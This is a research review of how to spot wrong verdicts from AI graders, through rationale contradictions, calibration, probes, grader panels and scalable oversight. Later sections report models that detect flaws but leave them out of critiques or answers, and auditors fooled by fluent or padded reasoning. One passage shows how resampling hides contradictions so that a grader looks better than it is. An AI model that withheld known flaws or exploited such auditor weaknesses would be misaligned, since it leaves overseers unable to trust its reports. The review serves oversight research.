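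In this example, contradictions are five times as common among wrong verdicts as among correct ones, so finding one multiplies the odds of an error by five, from 1 to 4 up to 5 to 4. The share of verdicts flagged for contradictions that are actually wrong depends heavily on the grader's overall error rate. If 5% of all verdicts were wrong, 21% of the flagged ones would be. If 40% were wrong, 77% of the flagged ones would be.

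For a true-or-false item, a contradictory verdict is wrong exactly when the rationale points to the right answer. For example, the invented grader that read the warfarin reply with the advice to check with a pharmacist noted the missing warning in 70% of its rationales, and 10% of the time its verdict contradicted its rationale. So 70% of its contradictory verdicts were wrong. If it had noted the missing warning in only 30% of its rationales, only 30% of its contradictory verdicts would have been wrong, and most would have been right by luck, despite bad reasoning.

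### Mistakes by the auditor

The calculation so far assumes a perfect auditor. A real one misses some contradictions and raises some false alarms. The table shows the results for the same invented grader when the auditor makes both kinds of mistake, assuming they happen at random.

| Auditor | Verdicts flagged | Flagged verdicts that are wrong | Errors caught | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
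| Perfect | 5.4% | 56% | 15% | 82.0% |
| Misses 20% of contradictions | 4.3% | 56% | 12% | 81.6% |
| Flags 2% of consistent judgments | 7.3% | 46% | 17% | 82.0% |
| Flags 5% of consistent judgments | 10.1% | 38% | 19% | 82.0% |
| Misses 20% and flags 5% | 9.1% | 36% | 16% | 81.6% |

False alarms do more damage than misses because consistent judgments are much more common than contradictory ones. A 5% false alarm rate nearly doubles the number of flags, and most of the extra flags are on correct verdicts.

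An auditor's mistakes may not be random, though. An auditor that regrades the work might catch more errors, but its flags would no longer measure contradictions.

### When people read the rationales

A direct test would report accuracy separately for verdicts with and without a contradiction. The closest study found in a search is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and explained every choice. Twelve AI graders judged the same pairs, and in some conditions wrote a sentence or two of reasons before each verdict. A small language model then read each rationale on its own and inferred which verdict it supported.

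According to the small model, rationales supported about 76% of right verdicts and 66% of wrong ones, where "right" means matching the person's choice. That gap, which would be a modest warning signal, mostly disappeared when people read 390 of the graders' rationales, half of them for wrong verdicts, without seeing the question or the answers. They correctly inferred the grader's verdict from 84.7% of the rationales for right verdicts and 86.6% of those for wrong ones. The small model's figures for the same rationales were 79.1% and 70.1%.

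Half the verdicts in the sample were wrong. The people's reading would have flagged about 56 verdicts, 46% of them wrong, and the small model's reading would have flagged about 99, 59% of them wrong. By Bayes' rule, the same flagging rates would make those percentages 18% and 26% for a grader with a 20% error rate. The margin of error on the people's comparison is about 7 percentage points either way, so a small effect is possible, but not a gap as large as the 12 points in the invented example.

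Few of these mismatches were strict contradictions. When a verdict was wrong, the rationale pointed to the right answer only 2% of the time, and in most of the other mismatches the readers couldn't infer any verdict from the rationale. The readers noted reasoning that contradicted its own stated conclusion in 1.8% of cases, or about seven rationales. The study is therefore good evidence that wrong verdicts usually come with supporting reasons, but it has too few contradictions to show how often a verdict is wrong when its rationale contradicts it.

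The task may also have made contradictions unlikely. A rationale that opens with "Response B is better because" already states the verdict, so the grader only has to repeat it. Mikhailov and colleagues removed every sentence with a word such as "better" or "equally". The small model still inferred the grader's wrong verdict from 59% of the remaining rationales and the person's choice from 22.5%.

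Another limitation is that only one person labeled each pair, and some criteria were subjective, such as which answer sounds more human. Some "wrong" verdicts are presumably differences in taste, and there is little reason to expect the grader's reasoning to contradict its verdict in those cases.

### Where the reasons may be better than the verdict

Contradictions seem more informative when explaining a verdict involves working something out, as in Mahmud's hardware study. When the models in that study reasoned before giving a verdict, they got all 15 contradictory cases right, which suggests that the explanation was right and the original verdict was wrong, though 15 cases is a very small sample. The results may differ from those in *PRIMEAPE* because deciding which answer sounds more natural involves much less working out.

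A model under pressure can also reason correctly but give the wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) asked reasoning models questions, then challenged their answers over eight rounds with doubts, appeals to experts and misleading suggestions. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then gave D. An auditor who trusted the reasoning would have recovered the right answer. These models were answering questions, not grading, but Brown and colleagues put graders under similar pressure with expert notes that overturned correct verdicts.

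The verdict can also be right when the reasoning is wrong. This happened in one of the two GPT-5-mini contradictions described earlier, and the reward model in *R1-Reward* sometimes reached the wrong answer in its reasoning before choosing the right one.

Checking whether a grader's reasons are true may be a better way to find wrong verdicts than checking whether they match the verdict. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) tested this idea on older models answering questions about short texts. Answers were more likely to be correct when the explanation was faithful to the text, and also when it supported the answer, but faithfulness was generally the better indicator. On one set of questions, checking faithfulness correctly predicted whether InstructGPT's answer was right 80% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues found something similar in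 graders. By an automatic measure, rationales for right verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the person's reasoning, compared with 21% to 23% for wrong verdicts. But this measure requires a person's reasons, and a team that has those usually has the person's verdict too.

### The missing experiment

In the missing experiment, each grader would judge several thousand answers that have known correct verdicts, such as programs with good tests. An auditor would infer a verdict from each rationale alone, and people would check a sample of those inferences. Researchers would then count each grader's right and wrong verdicts, with and without a contradiction. For scores or three-way choices, they would also need to count how often the rationale and the verdict were both wrong.

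The sample of verdicts has to be large because contradictions are rare. Estimating the share of contradictions with wrong verdicts to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 contradictions, or nearly 13,000 verdicts if 3% are contradictory. A margin of 10 points would take about 3,200 verdicts.

Some existing data could give an early answer. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, consistency and repeat agreement on the same stored judgments, but reported each separately. Cross-tabulating them would take almost no work, but GPT-OSS-120B was both auditor and labeler, which could exaggerate the link between contradictions and errors. The data behind *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* may be better, because the benchmarks establish which programs are buggy.

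### Poor graders and wrong verdicts

A grader that often contradicts itself may well be a poor grader, even if its contradictions don't identify its mistakes. Suppose grader A is right 60% of the time and contradicts itself in 10% of its verdicts, while grader B is right 90% of the time and contradicts itself in 1%. Each contradicts itself equally often on right and wrong verdicts. The contradiction rates rank the two graders correctly, but a contradictory verdict from either grader is no more likely to be wrong than its other verdicts. If someone pools 1,000 verdicts from each, 37% of the contradictory ones are wrong, compared with 25% overall, only because most of the contradictions come from grader A.

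The *PRIMEAPE* results partly fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the twelve graders, and its rationales supported its verdicts most often. Three small models came last on both measures. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published figures, is 0.78. Without the three small models it falls to 0.48, which could easily be chance with only nine graders.

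Even that may exaggerate the connection, because the small model that read the rationales interpreted some graders' more accurately than others'. It agreed with human readers on 95% of Gemini's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's. A grader that writes clearly would therefore seem more consistent than one that doesn't, whatever their actual contradiction rates.

A sudden cluster of contradictions may come from the software that records the verdicts rather than from the grader. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which an AI grader apparently found 190 correct answers, no incorrect ones and 10 retractions from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The program that extracted the verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every failure as a pass. In a case like this, comparing rationales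 with recorded verdicts would catch nearly every wrong verdict, because nearly every one would contradict its rationale. If the contradictions all run in one direction, there is good reason to check the software first.

### Confidence and calibration

Contradictions flag only a few verdicts, while most other warning signs give a number for every verdict. For example, a grader can state its confidence in words or figures, or a program can read the probability that the grader assigned to its verdict. Either measure is well calibrated if it matches how often the grader is right, so 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right.

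The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a grader gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right. It gives another 40 with 65% confidence and gets 60% of those right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

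A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful signal. A grader that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% it gets wrong. AUROC is a better measure for that purpose. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The contradiction check in the invented example scores only 0.56, because it doesn't distinguish most wrong verdicts from most right ones.

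*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured both properties in GPT-4 Turbo. The model compared chatbot answers from AlpacaEval and summaries from the TL;DR dataset, and its verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority human preference.

| Signal | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.55 | 0.194 | 0.55 |
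| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.64 | 0.196 | 0.73 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.72 | 0.039 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was about as useful for finding its errors as the invented contradiction check. The probability it assigned to its verdict was more useful, but just as overconfident. For the third signal, "simulated annotators", the researchers prompted the grader five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities.

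The name may overstate how much imitating particular people helps. When the researchers replaced the people's preferences in the examples with random ones, the calibration error on AlpacaEval rose only from 0.095 to 0.113. Most of the improvement over the ordinary token probability therefore came from varying the prompt and averaging.

Overconfidence is common in other graders. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. Calibration error based on stated confidence was 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error was higher with other signals, at 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with agreement across ten repeated runs.

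The worst results need some caution. Mistral-Nemo had a calibration error of 0.74, but its accuracy was 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Perhaps a pair counted as correct only if the grader was right in both orders, in which case guessing would score 25%, or perhaps many replies were unreadable. Either would raise the measured overconfidence without any change in the grader's confidence.

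### Repeat agreement

Asking the same question several times is a popular test of confidence because it works with any grader. If nine out of ten runs return "false", the confidence is 90%. This method does identify close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the most common verdict. The disagreement was concentrated in certain questions. About three in ten got the same verdict every time, while for 28%, more than a fifth of the runs differed from the most common verdict.

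A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. Most teams would probably need fewer, because the answers in this test were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also varied from run to run, so some of the apparent randomness was sensitivity to position.

Numerical scores vary more. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 graders score answers ten times each. The most consistent graders gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some gave it only 40% to 50% of the time. Many of these differences may be a single point, but the scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, where a single point can reverse a ranking.

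Neither study compared the most common verdict with the correct one. If a grader has a 2% chance of giving the wrong verdict on one item and a 98% chance on another, repeated runs will be nearly unanimous on both. Every run uses the same model and prompt, so a systematic error, such as misreading a requirement or favoring long answers, recurs in every run.

Mahmud's hardware study gives a rough idea of how common such repeated mistakes can be. When GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on a module all five times, it was wrong 13% of the time. Its verdicts were split on only 16 of the 228 modules, and its average accuracy implies that about 53% of its verdicts on those 16 were wrong. A team that treated a split as a warning would have flagged 7% of the modules and caught about 23% of the errors. That is close to what the contradiction check achieves in the invented example, but it takes five judgments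 per module instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that graders can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. When graders scored rubric items from 0 to 10 instead of marking them "true" or "false", their repeated judgments agreed more often in seven of eight settings. But GPT-OSS-20B's scores were less accurate on the 0-to-10 scale, as far as the two scales can be compared.

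### Signals inside the model

A grader's internal activations may contain information about its reliability that doesn't appear in its output. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used linear probes to extract it. They trained each probe to predict whether the verdict was right from a weighted sum of the activations at the last token the grader had processed. After training, a probe needs one run of the grader, compared with ten for repeat agreement.

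The probes learned from about 23,000 comparisons in a dataset called PPE. The table shows their calibration error on two benchmarks they hadn't seen.

| Grader and benchmark | Stated confidence | Repeat agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

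Probes were clearly the best calibrated on JudgeBench and the worst on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues explain that graders are right so often on RewardBench that their usual overconfidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probes are too cautious. The researchers consider this caution an advantage in areas such as medicine, where accepting a wrong verdict with high confidence is harmful. A less favorable reading is that the probes learned how often graders fail on the training data and applied that rate to an easier test.

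In a study of 64 open graders, Mukherjee and Sitaram also used internal signals to flag likely errors. They found that a grader that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. A team could estimate in advance how much a probe of these signals would help by checking how well surface features alone, such as length, predict people's preferences. In the study, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gain from the probe.

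Most teams can't use either method on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't give customers access to the activations.

### Disagreement between graders

A second grader can catch mistakes that the first one makes every time, provided that the two don't share them. Often they do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. A standard formula for the number of independent graders that would carry the same information is

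$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 10$ and $\rho = 0.21$, the result is about 3.5. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate graders, including those from different companies.

The five best graders in *PRIMEAPE* also agreed with one another more than with people. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, and in most of those cases they picked a winner where the person saw a tie. When one of the five was wrong, any given one of the others was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons.

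Graders may be most likely to share the errors they make most confidently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model graders with decision models, a cheaper kind of grader. The researchers collected 84 answers on which one decision model had been most confidently wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 242 of 252 judgments (96%), about twice the rate expected from how they usually grade. Adding a second grader would therefore have flagged almost none of the errors that a team most needed to catch.

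In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that teams shouldn't drop weak graders from a panel, because their disagreements mark difficult cases. Even a grader that is right only 30% of the time on a two-way choice is useful if a formula fitted to known answers reverses its votes. On four benchmarks, calibrated panels of all available graders produced better probabilities than panels of the five most accurate.

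Li's results are puzzlingly good, though, which makes them less convincing than the argument. On JudgeBench, the full panel of 38 graders achieved a log loss of 0.016, meaning it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. The best single grader in Tian and colleagues' tests was right on 77% of those pairs. Besides learning how to combine the graders' opinions, the formula may have learned something about how the benchmark arranges its pairs.

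### Grading only when confident

A signal that ranks verdicts by reliability can support selective grading, in which a team accepts a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The remaining items go to a stronger grader or a person, or stay ungraded. The share of verdicts the team accepts is called the coverage.

Jung and colleagues showed how to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. If $c$ is the grader's confidence, $\lambda$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the tolerated rate of disagreement with people, the aim is

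$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The team collects human verdicts on a few hundred cases. It then starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate that allows for sampling error, and it stops before that limit exceeds $\alpha$.

Suppose a team will tolerate up to 10% disagreement. At a threshold of 0.9, the grader accepts 200 cases and disagrees with people on 10 of them. The observed rate is 5% and the 90% confidence upper limit is about 7.6%, so the team can try a lower threshold. At 0.8, the grader accepts 300 cases and disagrees with people on 27. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, which is over 10%, so the team keeps the threshold at 0.9.

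That allowance for luck makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement on the TL;DR summaries and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different samples. The final system met the target in 90.8% of runs and accepted 55.7% of cases. When they used GPT-4's observed disagreement rate without the allowance, the system accepted about the same share of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. When they relied on GPT-4's own figure of 90% confidence, it met the target in 42% of runs.

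The system was also cheaper than using GPT-4 for everything. It sent each case to a small model first and used a stronger one only if the small model's confidence was too low. On chatbot conversations, it reached its target of 80% agreement while covering 79.1% of cases, and the two weaker models handled 88.1% of those.

A contradiction check alone couldn't select verdicts that meet the accuracy target. In the invented example, accepting every verdict gives 80% accuracy, and accepting only the 94.6% without contradictions gives 82%, so neither option reaches 90%. The check could still improve another confidence signal. A team could set the confidence of every contradictory verdict to zero, choose the threshold again, and see whether it can now accept more verdicts at the same target.

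### Confidence doesn't travel well

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested what happens to confidence scores when the new cases differ. Graders judged answers in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarization, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction to the scores in one area and applied it in another.

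Temperature scaling, a simple correction, pulls probabilities toward or away from 50% by dividing their log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a stated 90% becomes 75% and a stated 99% becomes 91%. Platt scaling adds a second number that moves all the scores up or down. In the main test, with eight small graders, Platt scaling fitted in one area made the scores worse in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labeled answers from the new area made them worse in 9%.

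Even after the best correction, these graders' stated probabilities were nearly useless for judging their reliability. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The graders averaged 0.414 before correction and about 0.243 after it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested separately, scored better, at 0.232 before correction and 0.180 after Platt scaling on the 16 labels.

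Temperature scaling also can't reveal which verdicts are wrong, because it keeps the scores in the same order. It only makes verdicts given 80% confidence correct closer to 80% of the time. A team still needs a signal that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The frequencies in the Bayes calculation may transfer just as poorly between tasks, so the rate at which contradictory verdicts are wrong in code review may not hold for medical rubrics.

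### What to do with a flagged verdict

The simplest response to a contradiction is to discard the verdict, but in the invented example this raises accuracy by only two points. It can also introduce a bias. In most of Gemini's contradictions in code review, it found faults in the code but accepted it, so discarding the contradictory verdicts would have removed far more acceptances than rejections.

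In training with rubrics, discarding a verdict can be worse than keeping it. Suppose the grader correctly fails the warfarin reply on the bleeding warning but gives a contradictory reason. The reply scores 0.5 with that item included. If the program drops the item, the score rises to (3 + 2)/(3 + 2), or full marks. Dropping the item for every reply in the group would at least keep the comparison fair, but the policy would then learn nothing about the warning from that question.

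**Re-scoring from the rationale** means having a second model read the reasons and work out the verdict they support. On a true-or-false item, this reverses every contradictory verdict, so it helps only if more than half of them are wrong. In the invented example, it would correct 30 wrong verdicts and make 24 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 80% to 80.6%. If the auditor also flagged 5% of consistent judgments and the program reversed everything flagged, accuracy would fall to 77.6%. In *PRIMEAPE*, re-scoring could have repaired only about 2% of the wrong verdicts, because the rationales for the others didn't support the right answer.

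Looking for contradictions is more promising for numerical scores, because a grader can identify the right faults and still deduct too little for them, as Mao and colleagues found. A second model could apply fixed deductions to the list of faults. It would need explicit rules, for example on whether to carry an error forward, or it might deduct too little as well.

Running the grader again is cheap and can show whether the contradiction was a random slip. Mikhailov and colleagues paid about $660 for 396,900 grader calls, or less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, the 11 runs that Yagubyan recommends would cost about two cents. On tasks like circuit review, it makes sense to ask for the reasons before the verdict in the new runs.

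Resampling until the rationale and the verdict agree can make a grader less accurate. It lowers the error rate from 34% to 30% for the warfarin grader whose rationales identify the missing warning 70% of the time. But if the rationales identify it only 30% of the time, resampling raises the error rate from 66% to 70%, because most of the discarded contradictions had correct verdicts. In both cases the final log contains no contradictions, so the grader looks better than it is.

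**Asking a person** is the only one of the four options that brings in a judgment from outside the model, but it is expensive. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* earned about $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each pair, so judging a pair on five criteria, with written reasons, cost about $5. At $5 a verdict, reviewing the 54 flagged verdicts in the invented example would cost $270 and find 30 errors, or $9 per error, compared with $25 per error for verdicts chosen at random. If contradictions gave no information about which verdicts were wrong, as the human readings in *PRIMEAPE* suggest for that task, reviewing the flagged verdicts would also cost $25 per error.

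The reviewer should judge the work before seeing the grader's verdict. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied people who read a model's reasoning about moral questions, some of it with planted errors. These readers noticed contradictions more reliably than omissions, but their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found a mistake. When the verdict was wrong, they also reported more errors in reasoning that had none.

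To decide which verdicts people should check, a team can first review a few hundred at random and note which ones had contradictions, split votes or low probabilities. It can then send people the later cases flagged by whichever signal found the most errors for the money. It should also keep reviewing some unflagged verdicts at random, because mistakes that a grader makes every time, with matching reasons and high confidence, will not trigger any of these warnings.

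## Overseeing AI systems through a grader's explanations

Sending doubtful verdicts to a person helps only if that person can tell whether a verdict is right. A pharmacist can check the verdict on the warfarin reply, but few people could check one on a long proof or a program of 100,000 lines. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human time. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

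Most proposals have an AI system help the human supervisor. A grader's rationale is a simple form of help, because someone who could never find a bug alone may be able to confirm it once a grader points to the line. The evidence so far comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

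### What each mismatch costs an overseer

If the warfarin grader writes that the reply never mentions bleeding and then outputs "true", an overseer with no medical training can still search the reply for the word, look up the drug interaction and correct the verdict. This takes a few minutes, but someone has to read the rationale to notice the contradiction.

The grader may correctly output "false" because of the missing warning but write only that the reply "could be more complete". The overseer then has no specific reason to check, and must either trust the verdict or grade the reply again.

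A rationale that gives a true but irrelevant reason can be worse. For example, if the rationale for failing a reply is that it states no maximum dose, the overseer can confirm this and become more confident in the grader, even though the grader would have passed a dangerous reply that included a dose.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much better models are at detecting flaws than at stating them. They trained language models on three tasks: summarizing one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting; judging whether a summary had a flaw; and writing a critique that named one. Each model learned all three tasks together, so any knowledge it used to detect flaws should also have been available for its critiques.

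To put the abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers and then chose between them in two ways. For detection, they kept the answer that the model thought less likely to be flawed. For critiques, the model criticized both answers, people judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious valid criticism. If $Q$ is the average quality of the answers kept, then

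$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{detection}} - Q_{\text{critique}}$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are flawed and the model detects every flaw. When it chooses between two answers, it picks a sound one 75% of the time, failing only when both are flawed. If its critiques name the flaw in only 60% of flawed answers, researchers who rely on those critiques, and pick at random when neither answer has a valid criticism, end up with a sound answer 65% of the time.

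The gap between what the models detected and what they stated was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. More capable models had about the same gap on summaries as less capable ones. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

Both signs of the gap have other possible explanations. A model might guess that the summary is flawed because it recognizes a careless author's writing style, in which case it has no specific flaw to state. Conversely, a model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in, and the person who checks it supplies the missing knowledge, which makes critiques look better than they are.

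More recent studies have found a similar gap between reasoning models' reasoning and the answers they give users. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), a problem about yarn contained two conflicting quantities. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the conflict and settled on one interpretation, but its answer didn't mention the conflict. *RPCBench* (2026) measured how often this happens when people ask for recommendations based on a faulty premise. Among responses whose reasoning identified the fault, 27% didn't mention it in the answer. The rate ranged from 12% to 73% across four groups of faults.

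In these cases the model's reasoning already describes the flaw, so an overseer who can read the full reasoning can find it. This is an easier problem than the one Saunders and colleagues raised, where the model's knowledge may never appear in text. But developers often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and then the overseer is no better off.

A model can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models could still give the right final answer after errors were inserted into their reasoning. When the errors were the models' own, a right answer followed less than 2% of the time in the study's tests. All three recent studies concern models that answer questions or make recommendations, so the rates for graders could be quite different.

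### Whether critiques help people judge

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and others looked for faults with or without eight critiques from a model. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Those given critiques took little extra time, and about the same share of their criticisms were valid (71% and 73%).

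This is good evidence because the researchers knew what the flaw was. Without a planted flaw, a rise in the number of criticisms might only mean that the model had persuaded people to complain more. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. A person could also do the task in about ten minutes, so the result provides little evidence about work that people can't check at all.

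Evidence from peer review is more mixed. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added AI reviews to its human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of the people involved. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, but found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Forty-nine percent agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The survey collected opinions about the reviews and did not measure whether the conference accepted better papers.

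People who all read the same critique may also make the same mistakes. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique of it, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could be chance, or the critique could have anchored everyone's rating. If anchoring is the cause, a team that relies on disagreement between reviewers to spot difficult cases would lose that signal.

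Human graders can also give verdicts that their reasons don't support. In the same trial, the AI inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the four original human reviews. If it read them fairly, the reviewer who gave the paper a 3 wrote a much milder review than that score implied.

### Checking the checker

If people can't check a grader's reasons, another model might. But then someone has to know whether the second model is reliable, and the same goes for any model used to check it. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested how well models spot faulty reasoning. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step correct, and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps.

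Three models then did two tasks. In the first, they received one step and everything before it, and had to judge whether the step followed. In the second, they received the whole solution and had to find the faulty step or report that there wasn't one. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Auditor | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Faulty step located exactly | Sound solutions flagged |
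|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When faults are uncommon, most of the flags from the whole-solution check are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain a faulty step. At these rates, o4-mini would flag 94 of those and 364 of the 900 sound ones, so 79% of its flags would be false alarms. Checking one step at a time works much better, and it may be the fairer comparison for a grader's rationale, which is often only a few sentences long.

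However, rationales are mostly prose, and o4-mini was worse at spotting faults in prose. The faulty steps it caught contained considerably more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the three auditors could catch more than 98% of faulty steps. But if one auditor's objection is enough to flag a step, the combination would also flag at least 30% of the sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

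The auditors were worse at detecting missing reasoning. When the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, the auditors still gave the solutions average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.2. GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, set the reference scores, and no person checked them, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. Still, an auditor that fills in missing steps for itself is a poor judge of whether a person could follow the rationale.

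### Fluent reasoning

An auditor also has to avoid being persuaded by reasoning that only sounds right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), graders judged answers to factual questions, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. The table shows the share of wrong answers each grader accepted without and with the reasoning, calculated from the paper's results on one set of 500 questions.

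| Grader | Wrong answers from Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the weakest grader accept far more wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude used the reasoning to find mistakes. Claude also wrongly rejected 44% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers when it saw the reasoning, compared with 9% when it didn't. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every grader accepted most of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right twice as often as Qwen3-8B (46% against 23%), so it was reasonable to accept somewhat more of its answers, but three of the four graders accepted almost all of them.

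Tu and colleagues then tested how much the form of the reasoning mattered. They added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers were correct. The added sentences gave the graders some reason to doubt the reasoning, but they had no effect on whether the answers were correct.

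The graders had to answer without reasoning first, so graders allowed to do so may do better. A team can check its auditor by running it with and without the rationale, then having a person review the cases where the rationale changed the auditor's decision.

An auditor's confidence may not show when its reasoning has gone wrong. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one model argue for an essay score and another audit the argument. They used the probabilities each model assigned to its own words to predict serious failures in its reasoning. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.80 for the arguing model and 0.63 for the auditor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A separate model decided what counted as a failure, so its mistakes could explain part of the difference.

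Adding another layer of checking helps if each layer is easier to check than the one below. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, but their results give it little support. People comparing two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers.

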